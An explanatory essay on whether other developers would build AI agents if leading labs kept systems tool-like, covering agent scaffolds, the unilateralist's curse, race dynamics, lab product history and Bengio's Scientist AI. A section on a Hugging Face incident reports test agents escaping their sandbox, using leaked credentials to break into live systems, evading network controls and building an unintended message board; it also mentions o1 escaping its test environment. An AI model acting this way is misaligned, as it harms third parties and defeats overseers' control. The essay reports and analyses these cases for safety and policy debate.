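# If cautious laboratories avoid building AI agents, will others build them anyway?

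## What separates a tool from an agent, and what would have to spread for others to build one?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human approval. A tool AI returns answers or predictions and leaves people to choose and carry out any actions. A route planner that displays directions is a tool, while a program that books the journey, pays for it and rebooks when a train is late is an agent. Frontier companies, which develop the most capable models, first reached the public with chatbots that answered questions. They now compete to build agents that write software, browse the web and operate computers.

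Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that very capable agents may deceive people and resist shutdown in pursuit of their goals, and that humans could permanently lose control of them as a result. They propose systems that explain and predict instead of acting. On this view, the leading laboratories should keep their strongest systems tool-like, at least until someone knows how to make agents safe. The usual objection is that other developers would build agents anyway. The strength of that objection depends partly on what building an agent requires and how much of that other developers already have or could get.

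### Two ends of a scale

The word "agent" has never had a settled meaning. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls that computer scientists were already embarrassed by the question of what an agent is in 1994. Willison gathered 211 definitions on Twitter before adopting the definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no standard definition. OpenAI stresses independence from the user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use.

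Lassiter and Bent treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, with five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is the ability to keep memory, context and intent consistent over time. Bengio and colleagues also think agency comes in degrees, but they list three factors: how intelligent a system is, how much its behaviour aims at a goal, and how many actions are open to it (its "affordances"), without which even a highly intelligent system cannot bring anything about.

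Fixing a bug can show both ends of the scale from tool to agent. Suppose an online shop charges customers twice when they double-click the payment button. At the tool end, a programmer finds the faulty function, pastes it into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The model suggests a changed line. The programmer reads it, decides whether to trust it, edits the file, runs the tests and deploys the new version. At the agent end, the programmer types one sentence describing the problem and leaves. The system searches the code, finds the function, edits it, runs the tests, sees one fail, edits again and deploys the result to the live shop.

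Many systems fall between a tool and an agent. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They keep the model, tools and request the same and change only the division of work. In their example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, they plan the research, and the system suggests search queries and provides summaries. When the user is a consultant, the system plans the research and does the reading, and the user can comment or pause it but cannot take over. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They support this with sketches rather than experiments, but the point hardly needs an experiment because commercial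 products already let users change the level of autonomy.

They also separate autonomy from agency. A program that runs unattended all day but can call only a calculator has high autonomy and very little agency. Bengio and colleagues worry about systems that combine a wide range of actions with little supervision.

Systems that fall between tool and agent will cause trouble for any policy. A commenter on the forum post *Tools want to become agents* observed that the two concepts are clear at the extremes and muddled in between. A laboratory could call a product tool-like because a person clicks "approve" before each command, even if that person no longer reads the commands.

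### The loop that makes a model act

A language model by itself does one thing, which is to take in text and return text that continues it. It also keeps no memory between requests. As Willison, in *How coding agents work*, explains, the software around a chatbot has to resend the whole conversation each time the user types something new. Developers call the software that turns such a model into an agent a scaffold, or sometimes a harness. A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a model in a loop, gives it tools and memory, and so makes it act as an agent. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle inside the company's own coding agent. For the double-charging bug it would run roughly like this:

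1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt. The prompt contains the goal ("customers report double charges, fix it"), a list of tools such as "run a command" or "edit a file", and the format in which to request them.
2. The model returns text. This is either a final answer or a request for a tool, for example a command that searches the code for the word "payment".
3. The scaffold picks the request out of the text and executes it on a real computer.
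4. The scaffold adds the result, here a list of matching files, to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats, with the model requesting an edit, then a test run, then another edit, until it returns a message with no tool request in it.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* notes that many scaffolds also limit the number of rounds. It distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step, so nobody has to know beforehand how many files need changing.

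The model only produces text. The system becomes an agent when the scaffold executes the model's requests without a person's approval. If the scaffold instead displays each request and waits, the same model is a tool. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction in the early 2010s, in a passage quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky wrote that both kinds of program calculate which action would score best, but a tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all software, and with scaffolds they can.

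Changing one setting in the software around a model can move a product from tool toward agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, on several plans, the company's coding agent would by default stop asking users to approve each action. An automated check now reviews the actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones.

The switch can also work against a cautious developer. A programmer who copies each of a chatbot's suggestions into a terminal, then pastes the output back and asks what to do next, is running the loop by hand. Replacing the programmer with a short script completes the agent. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn their own non-agentic design into an unguarded agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding it the observations that follow from each action. They look to technical guardrails, security around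 access to the system, and law to prevent this. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a planning tool, asked for the best plan, might propose its own conversion into an agent, because it is the most powerful resource its owner has. That is speculative, but the scripted loop requires only a user who wants an agent.

A basic scaffold takes little work to write. Willison says a simple loop on top of an existing model service takes a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes much more work. But even a very simple scaffold can perform well. *mini-swe-agent*, a free package from a team at Princeton and Stanford, has about 100 lines for the agent itself and a little more for supporting code. Its only tool is the command line, and it works with practically any model. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that, according to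 SWE-bench, human annotators checked for clarity and solvability.

The loop contributes a lot to such scores. The documentation for another version of the package, OpenJarvis' *mini swe agent*, gives figures of about 30% when a model must write its fix blind and about 77% for frontier models that can read files, run tests and try again. The comparison is loose, so these figures only roughly indicate the size of the effect.

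In 2024 the Princeton and Stanford team put much of their effort into special tools and interfaces for their agent. A year later, better models had made a lot of that unnecessary, and a stripped-down version of the agent worked nearly as well. SWE-bench now runs every model in this same minimal scaffold, so that differences in score reflect the models. The skill has moved from the scaffold into the model. Anyone can already download the scaffold, so whether others can build agents depends on whether they can get a capable model.

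### What goes into the model

A modern AI model is a network of many small calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, they feed the network enormous quantities of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but is mainly good at continuing whatever text it receives. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The processing power used to train or run a model is usually called compute.

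Post-training comes next, teaching the model to reason, use tools and behave as its developer wants. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is especially important for agents. In this method, a model tries tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the result correct. The method suits software well. The model tries to repair the payment function, a program runs the tests, and a pass makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models.

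Agency may not be only a setting in the scaffold. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training models to be effective also makes them more driven and agent-like, whatever their makers intend. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The example suggests that persistence and improvisation come from training and that a scaffold merely lets the model act on them, though o1 still needed some software to execute its commands. A base model in a loop would probably wander off the task, while a model with thousands of hours of practice at finishing tasks will keep going.

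"Keep the strongest systems tool-like" can therefore mean two different policies. A laboratory might train its models as it does today but decline to run them in unsupervised loops. Its models would then be very close to finished agents, and a thief, an employee or a customer with enough access could add the loop in an afternoon. Or the laboratory might change the training, as Bengio and colleagues propose. Their "Scientist AI" would learn to estimate how probable various explanations and events are, with no reward for results in the world. That should make it harder to convert into an agent, though by their own account not impossible. One use they foresee is as a guardrail that checks the proposed actions of other people's agents, so their plan allows for developers who build agents anyway.

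How a developer releases a model also determines what others can do with it. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders reach it through an API, the interface through which their software sends requests and receives outputs. The owner can refuse, monitor or cut off users. But a scaffold is just a program, so a customer can connect one to the API and build an agent unless the owner notices and stops them.

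### What another developer would need

A developer outside the leading laboratories who wanted a capable agent would need six things:

1. A strong base model. Pre-training one is the most expensive step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The alternative is to start from someone else's open weights.
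2. A training method, meaning a post-training recipe that produces a model able to reason, use tools and stay on a long task.
3. Tasks and data. Reinforcement learning needs a large stock of problems with automatic checks. Developers also use worked examples, which they can take from the outputs of a stronger model (distillation).
4. Chips, for training and then for use. Agents are hungry here, because the scaffold calls the model at every step and resends a history that keeps growing.
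5. Skilled labour, to write the training code, build the tasks, run experiments and work out why they failed. People can do this work, and increasingly AI systems can do some of it. AI-accelerated research capacity is the extra research and engineering that a team can get done because AI helps with that labour.
6. A motive. Somebody has to want an autonomous agent enough to pay for it and accept its risks. Money is the obvious reason, since a system that finishes the job is generally worth more than one that gives advice.

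Few developers would have to assemble all of this alone. Different organisations sometimes carry out different stages of a model's development, and a team that downloads open weights with the post-training already done receives the first three items in one file. It then needs enough chips to run the model, a free scaffold and a modest amount of labour. A team that wants to match the best closed models needs every item at close to frontier scale, and a shortage of chips or of good tasks could hold it back for a long time. The claim that others will build agents anyway is therefore easy to defend for the first team, but for the second it is a prediction about cost, speed and access. Either team would also need a motive, since a developer may have everything else on the list and still prefer to sell a tool.

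## How does the unilateralist argument run, and does its logic hold?

The objection that others will build agents anyway packs together at least five premises.

1. The leading laboratories abstain from building highly capable autonomous agents.
2. The means of building them, such as open weights, training methods and AI research tools, spread regardless.
3. Many developers therefore come to hold those means.
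4. At least one of these developers is willing to build an unrestricted agent.
5. One such agent is enough to cause serious harm.

If all five are true, the leaders will not prevent serious harm by abstaining. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the middle of the argument similarly. Once some actors can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, a growing number of others will be able to as well, unless somebody works to prevent it. Those actors will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives, so the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one is overconfident or careless. Carlsmith adds that the same abstract reasoning applies to many industries. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet they have not abandoned safety, possibly because markets, regulators and courts punish those who do.

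The argument fails if the word "agent" changes meaning between premises. Many developers can already build some kind of agent, but one that could do serious harm by itself may be much harder to build. The argument holds only if many developers can build the dangerous kind.

Even if abstention by the leading laboratories could not prevent every dangerous agent, it could delay the harm by several years or reduce the number of such agents. So people also go too far when they conclude from the argument that these laboratories might as well build agents themselves. To show that abstention is pointless, a critic would have to show that these gains are negligible or outweighed by the drawbacks of abstaining.

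### The unilateralist's curse

A well-known mathematical model supports the step from "many are able" to "at least one will". Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actions that any one member of a group can take alone and that affect everyone. They show that such actions will happen too often even if every member wants only the common good, because the most optimistic member decides for all. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, many people could have introduced wild European rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin decided that a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, whose descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

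The idea comes from auctions. Some bidders overestimate an item's value and others underestimate it, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. Even if the bidders are right on average, the winner tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse.

In the model, N actors each consider the same act, whose true value V* none of them knows. Each actor's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is smaller than x. If the act is harmful, the chance that a given actor goes ahead is p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one does is P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

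Suppose that releasing a powerful agent has a true value of −1, in arbitrary units, and that actors' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A typical error is then about as large as the harm. An actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The table shows what happens as the number of independent actors grows. Its last column gives the threshold each actor's estimate would have to exceed, instead of zero, to bring the group's risk back down to that of a single actor.

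| Number of actors | Chance that at least one acts | Threshold that restores 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.12 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.38 |

No actor in this example is reckless or biased, and each makes the right decision 84% of the time. Yet with twenty actors, it is almost certain that at least one will carry out the harmful act. Bostrom and colleagues prove that this chance approaches 100% as the number of actors grows, unless errors are limited in size and the act is so harmful that even the largest possible error wouldn't make it look worthwhile.

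The chance that someone goes ahead depends heavily on how obvious the harm is. If the true value is −3 instead of −1, with errors of the same size, the chance that at least one of twenty actors goes ahead falls from 97% to about 3%. Better evidence that an agent is dangerous would have a similar effect by shrinking the errors. The curse is worst when the danger is real but sensible people can still disagree about it, which fairly describes the present dispute over AI agents.

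### How a group can lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, people who aim to serve the common good and could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three ways to follow it.

The five actors in the example can share their estimates, and if they all followed the average, they would go wrong only about 1% of the time. But discussion takes time, the actors may still disagree afterwards, and the information may be dangerous to share. A laboratory that explained exactly why it was worried about a training method could end up teaching the method to its rivals.

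Actors who cannot communicate can still correct for their own optimism. Each one asks what it would mean if all the others had considered the same act and decided against it. It would probably mean that its own estimate is too high. If five actors each require an estimate of at least 0.83 before acting, the chance of the harmful act falls from 58% to 16%. An act with a true value of +1 would still go ahead more than 98% of the time, because only one of the five has to reach that threshold. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when good and bad acts are equally common, the threshold with the best overall results is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. They doubt that people can make such calculations in practice, because the value of a real decision is seldom given as a single number.

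The third way is for actors to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go if they cannot hold one. A majority vote among the five actors would approve the harmful act about 3% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the risk back to 16%, although nobody would accept that rule. Biologists did something similar in mid-1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

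National law has a weakness here because the same problem arises among governments. Even if every developer obeys its own government, the most optimistic state permits what the others forbid.

The curse can also apply to vetoes. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, stresses that a person who can block something alone may do so by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues include such cases in their model and give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A rule that let any one state or company veto a new agent would stop harmful agents, but also too many good ones. An agreement that needs everyone's signature has the same weakness, since one pessimist can block it.

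### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that history is full of people who were right to defy the majority. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. According to the post, people who want to try something new already face punishment, lack of money and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle.

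Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They say it is not at all clear that the principle would have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it in the past. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called embarrassing.

They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. If acting alone really has done more good than harm, they offer two explanations with different consequences for policy. Past societies may have pressed so hard for conformity that the curse pushed them back towards a sensible balance. In that case, lifting the curse could do damage wherever the pressure to conform remains. Or humanity may have been lucky. Its pursuit of science and invention amounted to one very large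 gamble, and the good result is no reason to keep gambling in the same way.

The pressure to conform looks weak among AI developers, because being first wins them money and prestige. The historical record is also a poor guide to acts that nobody can undo. Society could have ignored Galileo if he had been wrong, but it might not be able to ignore an agent that resisted shutdown. The objection is therefore much stronger against conformity as a general rule than against extra caution about highly capable agents.

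Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. Institutions often guard against the curse even when no one in them has heard of it. Governments negotiating a treaty, for example, have to share their estimates of costs and benefits. A researcher who finds a promising but doubtful drug can safely pass it on to later trials, which exist to catch side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has not built such protections: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He names future AI as a case that combines all three. His argument also implies that the curse should weaken as regulators catch up.

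### How building agents differs from the model

Everyone in the model wants the common good and merely misjudges it, but AI developers also want profit, power and an advantage over their rivals. A company that expects to gain from an act that harms everyone else can go ahead without making any mistake. Telling it to discount its optimism will not help, because its estimate of its own gain may be accurate.

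*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) starts from this wider range of motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. On this account, arguments and shared evidence can reduce the danger from honest mistakes but do little about people who want to cause harm. This mixture of motives makes somebody more likely to build a dangerous agent than the curse alone would suggest, and it weakens the principle of conformity as a remedy.

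The worked example also assumes that the actors' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research, use similar methods and often face the same investors and laws, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of the five actors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one acts falls from 58% to about 41%. If all five make exactly the same error, it falls to 16%, as if there were only one actor. Treating each developer as independent can therefore exaggerate the risk that at least one acts. But correlated errors also make it more likely that many developers will be wrong at the same time.

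Laboratories also react to one another. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the unilateralist's curse to AI and warn that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. They add that fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this fear mathematically as a race. Each player chooses whether to wait or deploy, and a disaster would hurt all of them equally. Because the risk of disaster appears identically in every player's payoff, it cancels out when a player compares the two choices. Only the fear of coming second remains, so the players race however terrible the disaster would be. This result depends on the strong assumption that a player cannot make the disaster less likely by waiting. If a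 player believes its rivals would wait too, its own restraint does reduce the risk, and the size of the disaster affects its choice again. If the leaders abstain, other developers could therefore become less willing to build agents, because they would no longer fear falling behind. Some could also be tempted by the chance to take the lead.

The model also leaves out the resources needed to act. Anyone with a few rabbits could release them, but a developer needs a strong AI model, chips and skilled labour to build a capable agent. Bostrom shows how much this matters by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and somebody would soon have used it to destroy cities. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.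 More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons. Presumably as many people were willing to do harm in the real world as in the imagined one, but far fewer were able to.

### Able and willing

A slightly different formula takes both ability and willingness into account:

P = 1 − Π(1 − cᵢwᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the chance that actor i is able to build an agent of a given capability within a given period, and wᵢ is the chance that it is willing to do so if able. Their product is the chance that actor i builds the agent. The symbol Π means multiplying together each actor's chance of not building it, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. If every actor is able, and willingness comes only from misjudging a harmful act, the formula becomes the one that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use.

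Sotos (2017) makes a similar division in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. The paper's model estimates how long civilisations survive, using one parameter for how deadly their biotechnology is and another for their psychology and social conditions.

Nobody has measured c and w for AI developers, so the formula can only illustrate how the argument works. If ten developers each have a 50% chance of being able to build a dangerous agent and a 10% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one builds it is 40%. Restrictions on access to chips or models lower c, while agreements, laws and social pressure lower w. Halving either c or w for every developer reduces that chance to 22%.

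The result changes if willingness is concentrated in one developer. Suppose that nine of the ten developers each have only a 1% chance of being willing and the tenth has a 90% chance. The average is almost the same as before, and the chance that somebody builds the agent is 47%. An agreement that completely binds the nine cautious developers would lower that chance only to 45%, while cutting the tenth developer's chance of being able to build the agent from 50% to 10% would lower it to 13%. Agreements among already reluctant developers therefore achieve little here, and almost everything depends on the tenth developer's access to what it needs. An agreement helps more when many developers are each a little tempted, or when its members also control what the determined developer needs.

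Both c and w can change. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in the long run let actors develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, on widely available hardware. That would raise c and make restrictions on chips less effective. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on global rules if they can get many of the benefits of AI from safer systems. Such an agreement would lower w. The developers' chances are also correlated, because a single release of open weights can raise c for thousands of them on the same day, so the formula's assumption that the actors are independent is only approximate.

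Some defenders of tool AI reply that the leaders do not have to hold back forever, because they could keep their strongest systems tool-like for a few years and use them to work out how to make agents safe. During that time, only developers near the frontier could build the most dangerous agents, so only a few would have to agree to hold back. The length of the delay matters a great deal. If the chance that some outsider builds such an agent were a steady 5% a year, the total chance would be 14% over three years but 64% over twenty.

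Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, argues that a small group could agree to a pause. She names Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all lead AI companies and say that AI poses a huge risk. She asks whether a pause would really not happen if they decided together that they wanted one. She accepts that China's leader would have to agree too, but sees no reason to assume that he would refuse to talk. The post does not show that any of these people would accept a pause or that anyone could verify one, but it weakens the claim that an agreement is impossible simply because the world has so many developers.

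Even with only four actors, the worked example gives about a 50% chance of the harmful act if each decides alone. The leaders would have to bind themselves to a joint decision, and their lead over everyone else would have to last longer than the safety work. They would also have to agree on what counts as an agent, which is hard when a change of settings can turn a tool into one. A complete pause in developing more capable systems would give inspectors a clearer rule to check, but it would also deprive safety researchers of better tools, so the pause might have to last longer.

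## Have the leading laboratories kept their own systems tool-like?

The leading laboratories have not kept their own systems tool-like. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all offer agents to the public and compete to make them more capable, and they reached this point in about two years. The objection that others will build agents anyway assumes that a cautious leader holds back, which none of these companies has done.

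### From chatbots to agents

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic announced a public test version of "computer use", a feature that let customers' software direct its Claude model to look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type. The company warned that it was still experimental and prone to errors.

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, which could use its own web browser to fill in forms and order groceries. At first only American subscribers on the $200-a-month plan could use it. Operator handed control back to the user for logins and payment details and asked for approval before placing an order, so a person still took the riskiest steps. That July, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and draw on a user's email and other accounts.

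Coding agents meanwhile became a large business. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in May, the same month OpenAI launched a rival, Codex. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of general release.

In 2026 the companies turned to personal agents for everyday use. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's Muse.

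People also approve fewer of an agent's steps, as the new default in Claude Code shows. Where the laboratories have shown restraint, they have mostly limited who may use an agent. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations.

### Why the companies build them

The companies are fairly open about their motives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic describes itself as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Anthropic also says that commercial success pays for its research and gives it influence over policy and industry norms.

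Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, paraphrased Anthropic's position more bluntly in a 2026 interview with Yoshua Bengio. On his reading, the company thinks that what it expects to do should probably be illegal, but that it has to go ahead because others would do it more dangerously. Bengio agreed and called this locally rational, since a company that puts safety first may drop out of the race and become irrelevant. The leading laboratories already use the argument that others will build agents anyway, and each counts its rivals among those others.

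Gwern Branwen predicted much of this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. The first half of the argument is economic. The slowest step in a process limits its speed, and as AI improves, that step is increasingly the person's. Suppose an AI system spends 54 minutes fixing the double-charging bug and a programmer spends 6 minutes checking the result. Removing the programmer saves only 10% of the time. If a better system does its part in half a minute, the same check takes up more than 90% of the total, and removing it makes the process thirteen times faster.

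A careful company might accept the delay of human review if it caught serious mistakes. Branwen argues that people eventually stop adding anything, citing chess. When grandmasters first teamed up with chess programs, they chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the human's mistakes, including slips of the mouse. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a programmer who knows what the shop's owner would never want may remain useful for much longer.

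Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A tool has to learn from whatever data people give it, while an agent can choose which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to think about each question. In statistics, an experiment that shifts its effort towards the most uncertain cases as results come in can be at least 50% more efficient than one that divides its effort evenly in advance. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because the agent can choose to only answer questions where acting does not help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it does not show how large the agent's advantage would be.

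Branwen also stretches the meaning of "action" to include a network's selection of which parts of a text to focus on and how long to compute. A tool can do both, and neither lets a system affect the outside world. A model can also learn a great deal without acting, because pre-training on fixed text supplies much of its knowledge. The advantage of agents is that they can try things and see what happens, which is how reinforcement learning produces good coding agents.

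Bengio answers that a system that only predicts could estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal, and someone else could then run the best one. That would keep some of the benefit, but people would again be the slowest step. The product history fits Branwen's prediction, though we cannot tell from it how much of the shift happened because systems became more capable and how much because customers wanted to save labour.

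### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model by giving them security problems in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

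From 8 July, agents escaped the sandbox. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test problems and used login credentials that people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the company's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

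There had been warnings. In May an agent tried to get around the network controls when it could not reach files it needed for a spreadsheet task. Another left a note asking any other agent to upload a missing file, and over time the agents built a message board that OpenAI had not intended. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the tests, but the staff on call advised against stopping them. OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

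OpenAI says the attack happened because the models were trying to solve their test problems, and it warns that persistence is valuable but can make misaligned behaviour worse. This is a problem for anyone who sells agents, because customers pay for persistence. Bengio, who had warned about such behaviour for years, discussed the year's incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* and noted that some of the agents' actions would be crimes if a human took them.

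The model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A laboratory that sold only a question-answering service could have had the same accident if it trained and tested agents internally. A promise to keep products tool-like is therefore not enough, and a cautious laboratory would also have to limit what it trains and runs internally. The incident is weaker evidence about the agents that customers use, because OpenAI says its product monitoring would have detected the activity as unsafe.

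California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law, and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices.

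*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes a further allegation that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing, then refused to give full details. These are one side's claims in a case that has just begun. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If so, other laboratories face the same problem.

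### Scientist AI

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has made the best-known attempt to build an alternative to AI agents. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the Scientist AI that he and colleagues had proposed earlier that year.

At its centre is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. An example in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor might return 0.05. Two changes to ordinary training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals:

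1. Developers label the training data so that "someone claimed X" looks different from "X is true". Proven theorems, measurements and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Almost everything else is a record of what somebody said, which the predictor has to explain instead of imitating. It can then learn from a manipulative email without learning to write one.
2. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero compares this with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to make accurate predictions. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. The predictor has no such incentive, because its score depends only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data.

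When the predictor serves as a guardrail on other companies' agents, it estimates the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit people have set.

By late 2026 LawZero had more theory and money than working technology. In July it published a mathematical safety case. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) summarises the result that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. The result does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

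Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero would begin by training small models and further training existing ones, although the second method loses the mathematical guarantee. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, which would have to come from companies, governments or philanthropists. Wiblin reports that critics fear Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the frontier is moving so fast and costs so much to match.

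Even this programme no longer aims only at tools. Bengio said in the interview that the world is demanding agents, and that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is a safe agent. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule. LawZero would build the agent and the guardrail into the same network and train them together so that the agent does not learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

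This is also Bengio's main answer to the worry that others will build agents. Bengio thinks companies cut corners because they don't know how to be both safe and competitive, and that if LawZero could show them how, most would adopt its approach for commercial reasons and governments would find it easier to regulate the rest. This is plausible for companies that would prefer to be safe, provided the safe agent is as capable as the alternatives, which nobody has yet shown. It doesn't address developers who want an unrestricted agent. Bengio concedes that somebody could remove the guardrail, and therefore also wants a treaty between countries, with verification.

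### A leader that does not yet exist

The objection assumes that the leading companies hold back from building agents, and currently none of them does. The objection could still be right about what would happen if they did, but everything known about how fast agents spread comes from a world in which the leaders help to spread them. They rent out, under usage policies, models trained to act, explain in public how their scaffolds work, and show everyone else which products sell. Even criminals benefit. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that used frontier models alongside ones the attackers could run themselves.

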